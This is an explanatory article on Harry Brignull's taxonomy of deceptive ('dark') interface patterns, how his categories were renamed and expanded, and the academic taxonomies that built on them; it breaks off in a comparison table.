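# Harry Brignull's taxonomy of deceptive patterns and how it changed

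## The 2010 idea and the original categories

A deceptive pattern is a recurring interface design that tricks, pressures or obstructs users to the benefit of the business. Examples include an airline booking page with the insurance box already ticked and a gym website that lets people join in minutes but cancel only by post. In 2010, Harry Brignull, a British user experience designer, gave these designs their first common name, dark patterns. He also sorted them into a taxonomy, or set of types, with names such as roach motel and sneak into basket. Researchers and regulators have since built many more taxonomies. Brignull's original term now appears in law. *Deceptive Patterns* (Brignull, 2023) quotes definitions of it from the EU's Digital Services Act and from the privacy acts of California and Colorado.

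User experience designers plan how people move through a website or app, and try to reconcile what users need with what the business wants. Brignull had a doctorate in human–computer interaction, and around 2010 his design work included iPad apps and broadband packages that customers install themselves.

### A pattern that works as intended

Brignull started from the design pattern, a reusable solution to a common design problem. One example is the standard sign-in box, which has fields for a username and password, a button, and a link for people who have forgotten their password. Designers also used the word "antipattern" for the opposite, a common design mistake made without any intent to trick the user.

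On 8 July 2010, in a blog post called *Dark Patterns*, Brignull pointed out that some bad design confuses people on purpose. Its designers build it carefully, using a good knowledge of psychology, to get users to do things they would not otherwise do. He proposed the name dark patterns and asked readers for examples, because he was preparing a short talk for a design conference in Brighton that September.

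Brignull gave five examples of his own. Low-cost airlines added insurance to customers' baskets without being asked. Social networks such as Facebook made it hard for users to reduce their connections or remove content from public view. Some mailing lists made users log in with a long-forgotten password before they could unsubscribe. Some services asked for a person's email or Twitter login to find friends, then wrote to those friends in that person's name. The last example came from physical supermarkets, which sold goods in bundles of different sizes so that shoppers could not compare prices. All five reappeared in some form among the categories he named.

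The post also limited the idea to tricks in "above-board products and services". Brignull excluded outright scams, which he thought clumsy and easy to spot. The idea therefore covers a well-known airline's misleading form but not a fake bank page that steals passwords.

Accounts of the date differ slightly. Brignull remembers first writing about the subject in May 2010, while Wikipedia's *Dark pattern* dates the coinage to 28 July, when he registered darkpatterns.org. The blog post appeared twenty days before the domain was registered. By 21 September the technology press had picked up the talk. Engadget's *'Dark Patterns' gives name and definition to scammy web design practices* (2010) says its reporter had expected newly invented tricks but found familiar ones, so common that readers would recognise almost every example.

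### A site for naming and shaming

Dark Patterns opened at darkpatterns.org in August 2010 as a wiki. Its home page carried a call to embarrass organisations into giving up deceptive patterns, and contributors sent in screenshots with the company's name attached. This sometimes worked. After a contributor complained that the audiobook seller Audible was hiding monthly charges in its checkout, the company replied on the wiki and rewrote its checkout pages in October 2010. Vandals later forced Brignull to close the wiki and take submissions by email.

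Brignull wanted publicity, so he chose category names that were intriguing and easy to remember. In *Part 3* of Deceptive Patterns, he later described the result as a "rallying cry to action" rather than a rigorous classification. The categories overlap. The wiki's definition of roach motel covers most of the other types on the site, and its definition of bait and switch comes with a warning that many of the other types involve one. One insurance page from the British motoring company RAC counted as both sneak into basket and price comparison prevention. It is therefore best to read the categories as labels for tricks, several of which can appear on one page. They are easier to tell apart when sorted by what goes wrong for the user, though Brignull did not arrange them that way in 2010.

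### Money

Hidden costs are charges, such as delivery, tax or fees, that first appear at the last step of the checkout. In August 2010 Hotels.com listed a room at £187 a night, and the walkthrough in Dark Patterns' *Hidden Costs* shows the site adding more than £50 in guest charges, taxes and fees on the booking page. The business looks cheaper than it is while people are comparing prices, and by the time they see the real total, they have put in time and effort and are more likely to carry on. In a 2011 essay, List Apart's *Dark Patterns*, Brignull played the part of an "evil web designer" and recommended keeping the surcharge small, because most customers would leave if a site added $100 to a $20 purchase, but hardly any would think it worth starting again elsewhere over a few dollars.

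With sneak into basket, the user sets out to buy one item and the site adds another, often through a box already ticked on an earlier page. Comet, a British electronics chain, added a case to iPad orders. The travel agency Travelocity preselected "yes" to a question about insurance on a cluttered review page. Both relied on the default effect, people's tendency to keep whatever option is already selected. The seller often keeps the unplanned sale. Travelocity's insurance cost $19.95, which Dark Patterns' *Sneak into Basket* judges to be just below the amount that would make someone phone a call centre to cancel.

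People confuse hidden costs with sneak into basket because the customer pays more than expected in both cases. Hidden costs raise the price of the item the user chose, usually with nothing to untick, while sneak into basket adds a second item, which an alert user can remove, without changing that price. The wiki did not always follow this distinction. It listed the picture agency iStockPhoto under sneak into basket for preselecting the largest and most expensive size of each photograph, although the user got only the picture they wanted.

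Price comparison prevention means hiding or scrambling prices so that users cannot easily tell which option is cheaper. On the cinema site Fandango, visitors had to choose a film, a date and a showing before seeing the ticket price, then repeat the process for the next film. People give up comparing and choose on other grounds, which benefits the seller of the more expensive option. Dark Patterns' *Price Comparison Prevention* also lists the insurer Direct Line for keeping its products off comparison websites, though this is more a commercial policy than an interface design. It also includes London's Oyster travel card, whose fares were so complicated that some passengers could save £5.50 a day by carrying two cards.

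Forced continuity begins with a free trial that requires a credit card. When the trial ends, the company starts charging without an adequate reminder or a quick way to cancel, and it earns money from people who forgot or never understood. The wiki first called this "Silent Credit Card Roll-over". Dark Patterns' *Forced Continuity* explains that the site changed the name to match the term marketers already used.

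Brignull did not think every trial that rolls over into a paid subscription was dishonest. In the 2011 essay he placed three companies on a scale. At one end, Apple's MobileMe service explained the charge prominently at sign-up and sent an email seven days before it was due. A DVD rental firm explained the charge just as well but sent no reminder. He found that case hard to judge, because the firm had to cover the cost of posting discs and might not be able to afford the trial otherwise. At the other end, a credit-rating service implied in the first line of its explanation that it needed the card only to check the customer's identity, then disclosed the monthly charge at the end.

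### Getting out

A roach motel is easy to get into and hard to leave, so the company keeps the fees or the audience of people who have already decided to go. *Responsible Design Part 9 of 14* (Mazumdar and Bhue, 2022) traces the name to an American cockroach trap whose slogan was that roaches check in but don't check out. The plainest example in Dark Patterns' *Roach Motel* is the gym chain LA Fitness, which let members join online in a few steps but made them write a letter to cancel. The family-tree site Geni signed new users up to 19 kinds of email and gave them 19 boxes to untick one at a time. By December 2010 it had added a single control for all of them, probably because of the wiki entry, the contributors thought.

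Forced continuity and roach motel often occur together, and the wiki's definition of forced continuity even includes the lack of an easy way to cancel. But they affect customers at different moments. Forced continuity relies on the customer not thinking about the subscription, so a timely email would defeat it. A reminder does not help a customer in a roach motel, who already wants to cancel but finds it difficult. A gym that is open about its monthly fee is still a roach motel if it makes membership hard to cancel.

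In *A paraphrased transcript of my talk at SMX Munich 2013*, Brignull (2013) treated the two as related but separate. His main example, the job site TheLadders, used both. It sold what looked like a one-month membership for $25 and disclosed the automatic renewal in small grey text on a grey background. Customers who found the setting to turn off renewal had to fill in every field of a form to cancel.

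### Consent

A trick question seems at a glance to ask one thing but, read carefully, asks another. It works because people scan web pages and seldom read them word for word. The business gets permissions or purchases that the user did not intend, and it can always reply that the words on the page were perfectly clear, as Dark Patterns' *Trick Questions* observed of an insurance question on Ryanair's site.

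Brignull's standard example is a sign-up form for *Wired* magazine from its publisher, Condé Nast. He dates it to October 2010 in his book, although the wiki listed it under August. Four rows of checkboxes about marketing messages appeared in smaller type at the bottom of the page. Ticking a box in the first or third row accepted the messages, while ticking one in the second or fourth row refused them.

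| Row | What a tick means | User who ticks nothing | User who ticks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send messages | No messages | Messages |
| 2 | Do not send messages | Messages | No messages |
| 3 | Send messages | No messages | Messages |
| 4 | Do not send messages | Messages | No messages |

Suppose a user filling in Condé Nast's form wants no marketing. If she reads the first row, concludes that a tick means yes and leaves every box empty, she has agreed to the second and fourth rows. If she instead notices the "do not" in the second row, assumes that every box works that way and ticks them all, she has agreed to the first and third. Taking each row as a single yes or no, there are sixteen ways to complete the form, and only one (ticking rows two and four and leaving one and three blank) refuses all marketing.

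A form with the same "do not" wording in all four rows would get four permissions from a user who ignores it, while the mixed form gets two. But the uniform form would get none from a user who ticks every box, and the mixed form gets permissions from that user too. Brignull compared a similar pair of boxes to a trammel net, a fishing net with layers of different mesh, where fish that slip through one layer get stuck in the next.

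Brignull also suggested why companies end up with such forms. An A/B test shows different users different versions of a design and keeps the one that scores better on a chosen measure. If the measure is the number of people who agree to marketing, a confusing form tends to beat an honest one, because the test counts mistakes as agreement. He gave no figures, but the reasoning seems sound. The mixed boxes lasted for years. *Trick Check Boxes* (Gray, 2017) recorded them on Wired's UK site in April 2017, and Brignull credits the EU's General Data Protection Regulation with making the technique illegal.

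In a bait and switch, a trick older than the web, the user sets out to do one thing and something different and unwelcome happens. The longest example in Dark Patterns' *Bait and Switch* is the British version of TheLadders in September 2010. The site offered free browsing of jobs that paid £50,000 or more. Visitors had to register, then go through a seemingly compulsory step of adding a CV, and when they clicked on a job, the site asked for a monthly payment. By then the company had added the CV to a database that it rented to recruiters for £349 a week. British law forbade charging job-seekers to see advertisements, so there was a free way to view them, but it was deep in the account settings.

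Confirmshaming is a later addition to the list. The user sees an offer with two buttons, and the one that declines is worded to make them feel foolish or mean. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, gives the example of a pop-up with the options "Yes, I want to save money" and "No, I prefer to waste money." The business gains subscribers who would rather accept than click on an insult to themselves. Confirmshaming is an odd category to list with trick questions, because it works only by pressure. Nothing is false or hidden, and users who give in know what they are agreeing to.

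### Attention

Misdirection draws the user's eye to one thing so that they miss another. Brignull notes in Deceptive Patterns' *Chapter 16* that stage magicians and pickpockets do the same. His favourite case was Experts Exchange, a site where members answered technical questions. Someone who arrived from a Google search saw a large sign-up banner over a blurred block that looked like the answer. The real answer was free to read on the same page, below a very long stretch of useless links. The site earned subscriptions from people who did not scroll. Dark Patterns' *Misdirection* explained that the site could not remove the answer because Google bans sites that show its search robots one thing and the public another.

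A trick question can look like misdirection because both exploit haste. In a trick question, the user sees the question and answers it but misunderstands the words, so plainer wording would fix the problem. Misdirection works through layout. The words may be clear to anyone who finds them, and moving them would fix the problem. The wiki's categorization was again rather loose. It listed the comparison site GoCompare under trick questions for putting its marketing opt-out behind a "more information" link, although the problem was that nobody would see the box.

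Disguised ads are advertisements made to look like part of the page. On the download site Softpedia, for example, an advertiser's prominent download button closely resembles the real one. Deceptive Patterns' *Disguised ads* explains that mistaken clicks bring the advertiser visitors who may go on to buy, and may earn the site more from its advertising space.

### Personal data

Privacy Zuckering means confusing users, through jargon and awkward settings, into sharing more about themselves than they want to. Both the name and the definition came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. Tim Jones suggested the name, after Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in an EFF article about the company's "Evil Interfaces". *How Facebook and Other Sites Manipulate Your Privacy Choices* (Pardas, 2020) lists some of the rejected alternatives, including Zuckermining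 and Facebaiting. The wiki's example was the privacy controls that Facebook introduced in 2010 and advertised as simple, although a user who wanted full privacy still had to work through several pages. The designer James Home had sketched a far simpler version. Dark Patterns' *Privacy Zuckering* called it unsurprising that Facebook had not adopted his design, since more private users could mean slower growth.

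In friend spam, a site asks for access to the user's email or social media account for a harmless purpose, usually finding friends who already use the service, and then sends out messages in the user's name. The site gets free advertising that appears to be a personal endorsement, and the user may learn of the messages only from friends. The book site Goodreads did this in September 2010 with a preselected box at the foot of its "add friends" page. Dark Patterns' *Friend Spam* includes a case that looked unplanned. Twifficiency, an app that posted people's scores to Twitter, was one developer's side project that grew faster than he expected, and the contributors asked readers to go easy on him. LinkedIn's use of friend spam cost it about US$13 million, according to Gizmodo Australia.

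## How Brignull revised and renamed his own list

Brignull's site still uses only two of the fourteen names listed on darkpatterns.org in February 2014: disguised ads and hidden costs. He has renamed or merged most of the others and dropped the rest. He has also renamed the site, because he now prefers "deceptive" to "dark".

### From fourteen types to eighteen

Brignull's 2014 list contained every category described above except confirmshaming. It also included forced disclosure, road block and faraway bill, which are no longer on his list. Judging by their names, these probably covered demands for personal details, obstacles in the user's way and bills that customers have to look for.

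An anonymous blogger popularised the word "confirmshaming" in 2016 with a Tumblr blog on the subject, according to Deceptive Patterns. Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, say it was added to Brignull's list in 2018. With the other three gone, the list had twelve types, all named in CareerFoundry's *What Are Dark Patterns in UX Design?* Brignull's list of twelve therefore took its final form in 2018, eight years after he coined the term "dark patterns".

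In the summer of 2023, Brignull replaced the twelve types with sixteen. His site now has the same name as his book, Deceptive Patterns, and lists eighteen. The two latest additions seem to be addictive design and currency confusion, since the addictive design entry contains the phrase "today in 2026" and the currency confusion entry cites research from 2025.

The table below shows what became of the twelve.

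| Old name | Current name | What changed in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Roach motel | Hard to cancel | Narrower: from any situation that is hard to leave to services and subscriptions |
| Forced continuity | Hidden subscription | From a trial that rolls over into charges to any recurring plan the user did not knowingly join |
| Trick questions | Trick wording | Wider: any misleading text, including labels and instructions |
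| Misdirection | Visual interference | From drawing the eye elsewhere to hiding or disguising information by any visual means |
| Sneak into basket | Sneaking | Wider: from an unwanted item to any relevant fact that the business hides or delays |
| Bait and switch | Sneaking | No longer a separate type |
| Price comparison prevention | Comparison prevention | Slightly wider: features as well as prices |
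| Hidden costs | Hidden costs | Little change, though sneaking now covers it too |
| Disguised ads | Disguised ads | Little change |
| Confirmshaming | Confirmshaming | Little change |
| Friend spam | None | Gone from the list |
| Privacy Zuckering | None | Gone from the list |

### What the new names cover

The old entry for roach motel described a design that makes it easy to get into "a certain situation" and hard to get out, with a subscription as one example. Deceptive Patterns' *Hard to cancel* treats the two names as synonyms but defines the type as a service or subscription that is easy to join and very difficult to cancel. Unlike the old name, the new one describes the problem, but some cases no longer fit. For example, Tesla sold car upgrades for over $4,000 through its app and at first refused refunds to owners who had bought them by accident. The upgrades were easy to buy and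 hard to return, but the owners had no subscription to cancel.

The site has a broader type for such cases, obstruction, defined as putting barriers in the way of what the user wants to do. Its entry lists both roach motel and price comparison prevention as forerunners, so obstruction overlaps with two other types on the same list. Brignull organizes the types more neatly in Chapter 19 of his book, *Deceptive Patterns*, where he makes hard to cancel a kind of obstruction and keeps "roach motel" as a nickname for cases where joining is easy and leaving is hard. A subscription that is laborious both to start and to stop would count as hard to cancel but not as a roach motel.

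Renaming forced continuity to hidden subscription changed the pattern's meaning more than the other renamings changed theirs. Forced continuity required a trial that ran out, but Deceptive Patterns' *Hidden subscription* uses an example without a trial. In the design tool Figma, a user who shared a file and chose "can edit" for the recipient started a new monthly subscription, which Figma charged to the sender's card without mentioning the cost anywhere on the screen. The DVD rental example from Brignull's 2011 essay would probably not count as a hidden subscription, because the customers had agreed to a clearly explained charge.

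The text in trick wording no longer has to be a question. Between 2010 and 2013, the airline Ryanair put the instruction "Please select a country of residence" on a dropdown menu in its booking form. Passengers who selected a country bought travel insurance. To decline it, they had to scroll down to "No travel insurance required", which was listed between Latvia and Lithuania, according to Deceptive Patterns' *Trick wording*. The same entry also classifies the menu as visual interference.

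On the Deceptive Patterns site, visual interference has replaced misdirection, which the *Visual interference* page lists as a forerunner. The main example there is the Tesla app, which showed the words "upgrades cannot be refunded" in small type with the lowest contrast on the screen. The faint text was enough to make the words easy to miss, without the distraction that a magician's misdirection needs. The book keeps misdirection as a heading, with visual interference, trick wording and confirmshaming beneath it.

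Sneaking has broadened in a similar way. The definition in Deceptive Patterns' *Sneaking* covers any deliberate withholding of information that matters to the user, but the example is still sneak into basket, with the British retailer Sports Direct adding a £1 magazine to customers' orders in 2015. In Deceptive Patterns' *Chapter 14*, Brignull lists sneak into basket as one of three kinds of sneaking, alongside hidden costs and hidden subscription. He also uses "bait and switch" there as another name for hidden costs, a much narrower meaning than on the wiki.

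The two categories Brignull removed, friend spam and Privacy Zuckering, were both about personal data, but the tricks are still on his site under other names. A complaint that Skype got users to upload their address books, the first step in friend spam, is now among the examples of sneaking. Facebook's privacy settings, once the example of Privacy Zuckering, are now the main example of obstruction. In 2018 users could accept Facebook's data settings with one click, but to refuse they had to open an unclear menu and move a switch that did not show whether they had succeeded. The list is weaker for having no type specifically about privacy. But "obstruction" describes how the trick works rather than its subject (or a person), so it also covers cancellation pages that have nothing to do with privacy.

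### The additions

Nine of the eighteen current types were not on the earlier list of twelve. They are obstruction, addictive design, currency confusion, preselection, nagging, forced action, fake scarcity, fake urgency and fake social proof.

Preselection is a new name for one of the oldest tricks in the collection, the pre-ticked box, which the wiki filed under sneak into basket. Deceptive Patterns' *Preselection* defines the type by its use of a default, whether that adds a product, a mailing list subscription or a donation, and credits the idea to later academic work. The site's collection of real cases has 85 examples of preselection and 18 of sneaking. The wiki's emphasis on shopping baskets had probably obscured how common the method was elsewhere.

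Nagging means repeatedly interrupting people with the same request. In 2018, Instagram asked users for months to turn on notifications, and they could decline only by pressing a button labelled "Not Now". Deceptive Patterns' *Nagging* compares the interruptions to a tax on refusing that ends only when people give in. Forced action makes people do something they dislike to get something they want, so it would cover much of what forced disclosure seems to have meant. The three "fake" types are false claims about limited supply, time limits or other customers' approval.

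Currency confusion comes from video games. Fortnite prices its items in V-Bucks, a currency that players buy in fixed bundles, perhaps weeks before they spend it. Deceptive Patterns' *Currency Confusion* shows the sum a player would need to do to convert the price of a 1,200 V-Buck outfit into pounds. If a bundle of 4,500 costs £27.99, each V-Buck costs about 0.62 pence, so the outfit costs about £7.46. Fortnite does not show that figure when the player chooses the outfit, whereas the old hidden costs pattern at least revealed the full price at the last step.

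Addictive design is harder to fit with the other categories because it works through repeated use, whereas most of the older ones concern one decision, such as a purchase or a consent, and the user can usually point to the moment when it went wrong. Deceptive Patterns' *Addictive Design* calls it a broad category and includes infinite scroll, autoplay, daily streaks and loot boxes, which are random prizes in games. The main example is the share-trading app Robinhood, which in 2018 gave users a digital scratch card that revealed a free share and in 2026 still gave new customers a random share worth between $2.50 and $200. The list is also divided unevenly, since infinite scroll and loot boxes share this one entry while fake scarcity and fake urgency have separate entries.

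### One checkout, several types

Renaming the categories could not stop them overlapping, as an example from the ticket sellers Ticketmaster and Live Nation shows. For some kinds of ticket, the checkout page added a magazine subscription, typically to *Rolling Stone* or *Entertainment Weekly*, unless the customer ticked a checkbox next to a confusingly worded question. To get a refund, customers had to download a form, print it, fill it in with a pen and post it. Dark Patterns classified the case as a roach motel but noted that it also involved a trick question and a sneaked item.

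These labels apply to different moments in the same purchase: trick question when the customer reads the page, sneaking when the magazine is added to the order, and roach motel when the customer wants a refund. Fixing one problem would leave the others in place. Even if the question were clear, a customer who overlooked the box would still have to post a form to get a refund.

On the current list, the same checkout would count as trick wording, sneaking and hard to cancel, and arguably as preselection and hidden subscription too. The case for preselection is that the default is to buy, even though the box starts out empty. The longer list of types gives the same page more labels, which is not much of a problem when describing a design but matters when counting deceptive patterns, because this one checkout could add one, three or five to the total.

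### From "dark" to "deceptive"

The site changed its name before it changed its categories. On 26 January 2022, a newsletter from Kara Dunford of the Web Foundation still cited DarkPatterns.org for the twelve types. By 27 April, when Shavzin-Dremeaux posted *Legal phrase* (2022) to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, the page title was "Deceptive Design – formerly darkpatterns.org". The name therefore probably changed between those dates. For about a year afterwards, visitors to deceptive.design would still have found roach motel and the other old category names.

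Brignull made the change on the advice of the foundation's Tech Policy Design Lab. Deceptive Patterns' *About us* says the change was meant to avoid language that could carry negative associations or reinforce harmful stereotypes. A notice on the site at the time, quoted in the forum post *darkpatterns.org has been changed to deceptive.design*, gave a second reason, that the new term was clearer. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had gone further in May 2021, directly linking the use of "dark" to mean "bad" to white supremacy. Brignull himself is milder in Deceptive Patterns' *Chapter 1. A primer on design industry terminology*, where he simply recommends phasing the word out in favour of more inclusive terms.

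The word "deceptive" does not fit every pattern on the list. Instagram's users knew what the app was asking for and knew they did not want it. Someone who has to telephone a newspaper to cancel a subscription may not be deceived either. Gray and colleagues kept "dark patterns" in 2024 for this reason. They acknowledged that a diversity council at the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computing, had listed the term as potentially problematic, but they found no other term that covered deceptive, manipulative and coercive designs.

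Brignull had already conceded in his book that not all of the patterns deceive. He generally prefers "deceptive pattern", but for that reason he uses "deceptive or manipulative pattern" with lawyers. The longer phrase also avoids a legal problem, because "deceptive" has a narrow technical meaning under the US Federal Trade Commission Act and an American lawyer would be cautious about applying it to everything on the list. He expected "dark pattern" to survive in the EU, where it is now a term in legislation, and doubted that everyone would agree on one name soon. He advised non-lawyers to describe the design clearly and accept that the terms would keep changing.

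His site has since adopted an even longer name. An earlier version of its history page gave the new term as "deceptive patterns", while the current one gives "manipulative, deceptive and coercive patterns" and treats the two-word version as an abbreviation. That answers the objection fairly well, although most readers will see only the abbreviation. The home page still opens with the statement that deceptive patterns "trick people into doing things they didn't mean to", but the next sentence also includes designs that simply stop people from doing what they want.

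### Eight strategies and no new taxonomy

In Part 2 of his 2023 book *Deceptive Patterns*, Brignull also tried sorting deceptive patterns by the human weakness that a business exploits. He set out eight "exploitative strategies", expanding on work by design researcher Colin Gray's team at Purdue University.

| Strategy | What it takes advantage of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting perceptual vulnerabilities | The limits of eyesight and attention | Small or low-contrast text |
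| Exploiting vulnerabilities in comprehension | Limits of literacy, numeracy, critical thinking and memory | Long-winded terms and conditions |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making | Cognitive biases, the systematic errors that all people tend to make | A preselected checkbox |
| Exploiting expectations | Trust that standard controls work in the standard way | An "X" button that means yes |
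| Resource depletion and pressure | Limited time, energy and attention | Cookie requests that are exhausting to refuse |
| Forcing and blocking | The user's need to finish a task | Compulsory registration before a purchase |
| Exploiting emotional vulnerabilities | Guilt, shame, fear and regret | A refusal button reading "No thanks, I want to be unhealthy" |
| Exploiting addiction | Habits that are hard to break | Infinite scroll and autoplay |

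Brignull decided against using the strategies as the headings of a new taxonomy, though they look like a more principled basis for one than a list of memorable names. In Chapter 13 of *Deceptive Patterns*, he explains that real designs seldom fit under one strategy. Trick wording on one website might exploit both users' expectations and the limits of their comprehension, while another designer could produce trick wording using different strategies. The strategies therefore explain why a pattern works, and a single pattern may involve several.

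Brignull doubts that any taxonomy could be complete. He compares designers to fighters in a kung fu film, who grab whatever is nearby, such as an umbrella or a mop, and throw it aside if it does not work. Designers can even get ideas for bad designs by reversing guidelines for good ones. He still finds taxonomies useful, provided that people remember "the map is not the territory" and ask what each one is for. In Deceptive Patterns, he notes that a European taxonomy of privacy tricks on social media helps people who work on that subject but is less useful elsewhere.

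Brignull's needs had changed since the 2010 publicity campaign. By 2023 he was also working as an expert witness in lawsuits over deceptive patterns, including one against the weight-loss company Noom that ended in a $56 million settlement. For that work he prefers a taxonomy that Arunesh Mathur and colleagues published in 2019 after examining thousands of shopping websites, because he finds it practical and strongly evidence-based. An expert witness may have to defend these categories under questioning, so it helps that they are based on documented cases.

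His current list also shows this preference. Mathur and colleagues grouped their patterns under seven headings: sneaking, urgency, misdirection, social proof, scarcity, obstruction and forced action. All except misdirection, a name from Brignull's own original list, are now types on his site. He put "fake" in front of urgency, scarcity and social proof, which narrows them. If a sale really ends at midnight, a countdown to that deadline would belong in Mathur and colleagues' urgency group but not in Brignull's fake urgency type.

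## Academic taxonomies that built on his or departed from it

The two most cited academic taxonomies of deceptive patterns started from Brignull's list. According to Gray and colleagues, Google Scholar showed 657 citations by December 2023 for a 2018 taxonomy from Purdue University and 454 for a 2019 one from a team mostly at Princeton. Both teams kept many of Brignull's names but grouped them under broader headings.

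### Five strategies from 118 examples

*The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (Gray, Kou and colleagues, 2018) examined what designers and other users were calling dark patterns. Two researchers spent two months searching the web, first for the term and then, to find unlabelled cases, for "design" alongside words such as "evil" and "manipulative". They collected 118 examples: 45 from social media, 40 from designers' blogs, 19 from news sites, ten from their own use of products and only four from Brignull's site.

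Gray and colleagues first sorted the examples into eleven of Brignull's types, all except confirmshaming. Most of the examples fitted somewhere, but the team objected that the list mixed context, strategy and outcome, which made its types hard to compare. Disguised ads, for instance, describes a kind of content, while bait and switch describes a general strategy that could involve any content. The team then went through the examples again without fixed categories, grouped them by what the designer seemed to be trying to do, and arrived at five strategies.

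| Strategy | What the designer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nagging | Interrupts users repeatedly with a request unrelated to their task | Uber's app urged drivers who wanted to stop for the day to carry on to an arbitrary earnings goal |
| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it needs to be, to put people off | TheLadders disabled text highlighting, so job-seekers could not easily copy an advertisement and look for the job elsewhere |
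| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays relevant information | The *Boston Globe* advertised a price of 99 cents and disclosed only on the sign-up page that it lasted four weeks |
| Interface interference | Presents the options so that some have an advantage over others | The TuneUp installer showed its "custom" option in grey, as if it did not work |
| Forced action | Makes users do one thing before they can do another | Windows 10 did not let users shut down without installing a waiting update |

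The team kept all eleven of Brignull's names, placing them under the last four strategies, while nagging was new. It also added subtypes, including intermediate currency, the use of purchased game credits to obscure real prices. Brignull's site now covers this as currency confusion.

The five strategies are easier to compare than Brignull's types, but the team had to infer the designers' motives from finished designs. The strategies also overlap. Salesforce made people agree to have their personal data transferred abroad before they could unsubscribe from a newsletter, and the paper uses this as an example of both sneaking and forced action.

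Academic work later influenced Brignull's taxonomy. Gray and colleagues traced five of the types he added to his site in 2023 to that work, and noted that he had not cited it and still gave his types no hierarchy.

### A crawl of 11,000 shops

A collection of submitted examples cannot show how common a pattern is, so in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) searched many shopping sites for patterns. They used automatic classifiers to narrow a list of 361,102 popular websites to 19,455 English-language shops. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, found 53,180 product pages on 11,286 of them. A second crawler then imitated a customer by choosing a size or colour, adding the product to the cart and going to the checkout without paying. In a test on 100 product pages, it reached the checkout on 66.

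The crawler saved the text of these pages in about 13 million pieces. The team replaced all numbers with a placeholder and removed duplicates, which left 1.3 million. A clustering algorithm then sorted the pieces by similar wording into 10,277 clusters, so stock warnings from different shops, for example, would tend to end up together. One researcher scanned all the clusters and kept the 1,768 that might contain deceptive patterns. Two researchers checked a sample of 200 for deceptive patterns and agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and one researcher checked the rest.

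"Dark Patterns at Scale" (2019), a study of about 11,000 shopping sites, found 1,818 instances on 1,254 sites, about 11% of those studied, and grouped them into fifteen types under seven categories. The most common types were low-stock messages (632), countdown timers (393) and messages about other customers' activity (313), none of which was on Brignull's original list. Confirmshaming was fairly common, with 169 instances. The other six types that correspond to patterns he named, including hidden costs and trick questions, accounted for only 91 instances, or 5% of the 1,818.

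Mathur and colleagues also described how each type works, using five attributes:

- **Asymmetric:** one option is harder to choose or less prominent than another.
- **Covert:** users do not notice how the design affects their choice.
- **Deceptive:** the design creates a false belief.
- **Information-hiding:** necessary information is obscured or late.
- **Restrictive:** the design limits the available choices.

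Confirmshaming is asymmetric but not covert, because users can see the attempt to shame them. Sneak into basket is deceptive and hides information, but it is not covert either, since the extra item is visible in the cart. Because a type can have several attributes, the scheme can account for overlap between tricks, which a list of names cannot explain.

### What the crawl missed

The team analysed only text, so it mostly missed tricks that depend on colour, size or position. The crawler also skipped home pages, search results and account creation, and it bought nothing, so it could not record what happens after a purchase. Five of Brignull's twelve types have no counterpart among the fifteen: price comparison prevention, bait and switch, disguised ads, Privacy Zuckering and friend spam. Shops may still use them. The crawler could not have found friend spam, for example, because it never shared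 an address book.

Even the 31 cases of "hard to cancel" were based on what shops wrote about cancellation. Sportsman's Guide, for example, disclosed in its terms that members had to call to cancel. A shop that put up obstacles without mentioning them would not have been counted.

For *About Engaging and Governing Strategies*, Mildner, Savino and colleagues (2023) asked six researchers in human–computer interaction to record themselves doing ten tasks on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter. The recordings, more than 16 hours in total, contained 44 of 80 patterns from earlier taxonomies and five new ones. Two of the new patterns keep people occupied for as long as possible, and three steer their decisions, for example through nested settings menus in which users get lost. With six reviewers and four apps, the study can show that these patterns exist but provides little evidence of how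 common they are.

### Real and fake countdowns

Mathur and colleagues counted low-stock messages and countdown timers whether or not they were true. They then tested the claims by sending the crawler back every four hours for five days. They called a timer deceptive if the same offer remained available after it ran out or restarted, as happened with 157 of the 393 timers. They judged 17 of the 632 low-stock messages deceptive. In 16 of those, the shop lowered the stock figure on a fixed schedule, and in the other it generated the figure at random.

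Brignull's fake urgency and fake scarcity would cover only these 174 cases out of 1,025. The true number of fakes is probably higher, because the team excluded every shop whose stock figure stayed the same between visits, including any that permanently claimed to have three left. Another 49 messages gave no figure to check.

The argument for counting true messages is that scarcity makes people value a product more and buy on impulse, often without noticing the effect. But a customer who wants the last pair of shoes benefits from knowing that it is the last pair, and the team itself placed countdowns to a free-shipping deadline in a grey area. The wider definition suits a survey because a researcher can apply it after one visit. Brignull's definition requires more evidence but is a better basis for accusing a company. The 2024 ontology described below also requires a low-stock claim to be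 misleading or false.

### Merging the lists

By 2022 regulators were publishing their own taxonomies, sometimes with new names for known tricks. Gray and colleagues combined ten lists into one ontology, a taxonomy that also defines how its types relate. The lists were Brignull's, four academic ones and five from public bodies, including the US Federal Trade Commission and the European Data Protection Board. They had 245 entries in total, and 262 after Brignull and the European board revised theirs. The revisions added no new types to the ontology.

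The researchers traced where each pattern first appeared, grouped similar ones and arranged them on three levels. A high-level pattern is a general strategy, such as obstruction, that could occur with any technology. A meso-level (middle-level) pattern is a way of carrying out the strategy, and its definition names the user expectation that the design defeats. A low-level pattern is a specific on-screen implementation, concrete enough that software might detect it. For example, price comparison prevention is a low-level way of "creating barriers", which is a meso-level kind of obstruction.

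The paper's abstract gives 64 types in the ontology, but its main text gives 65: five high-level, 25 meso-level and 35 low-level. Four of the 2018 strategies remain high-level patterns, and nagging has moved down a level as a kind of forced action. The fifth high-level pattern, social engineering, includes most of the 2019 material on urgency, scarcity and social proof.

| Brignull's name | Gray and colleagues, 2018 | Mathur and colleagues, 2019 | Gray and colleagues, 2024 |
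|---|---|---|---|
| Roach motel | Obstruction | Obstruction, as "hard to cancel" | Obstruction |
| Price comparison prevention | Obstruction | None | Obstruction |
| Hidden costs | Sneaking | Sneaking | Sneaking |
| Sneak into basket | Sneaking | Sneaking | Sneaking |
| Bait and switch | Sneaking | None | Sneaking |
| Forced continuity | Sneaking | Sneaking, as "hidden subscription" | Forced action |
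| Disguised ads | Interface interference | None | Sneaking |
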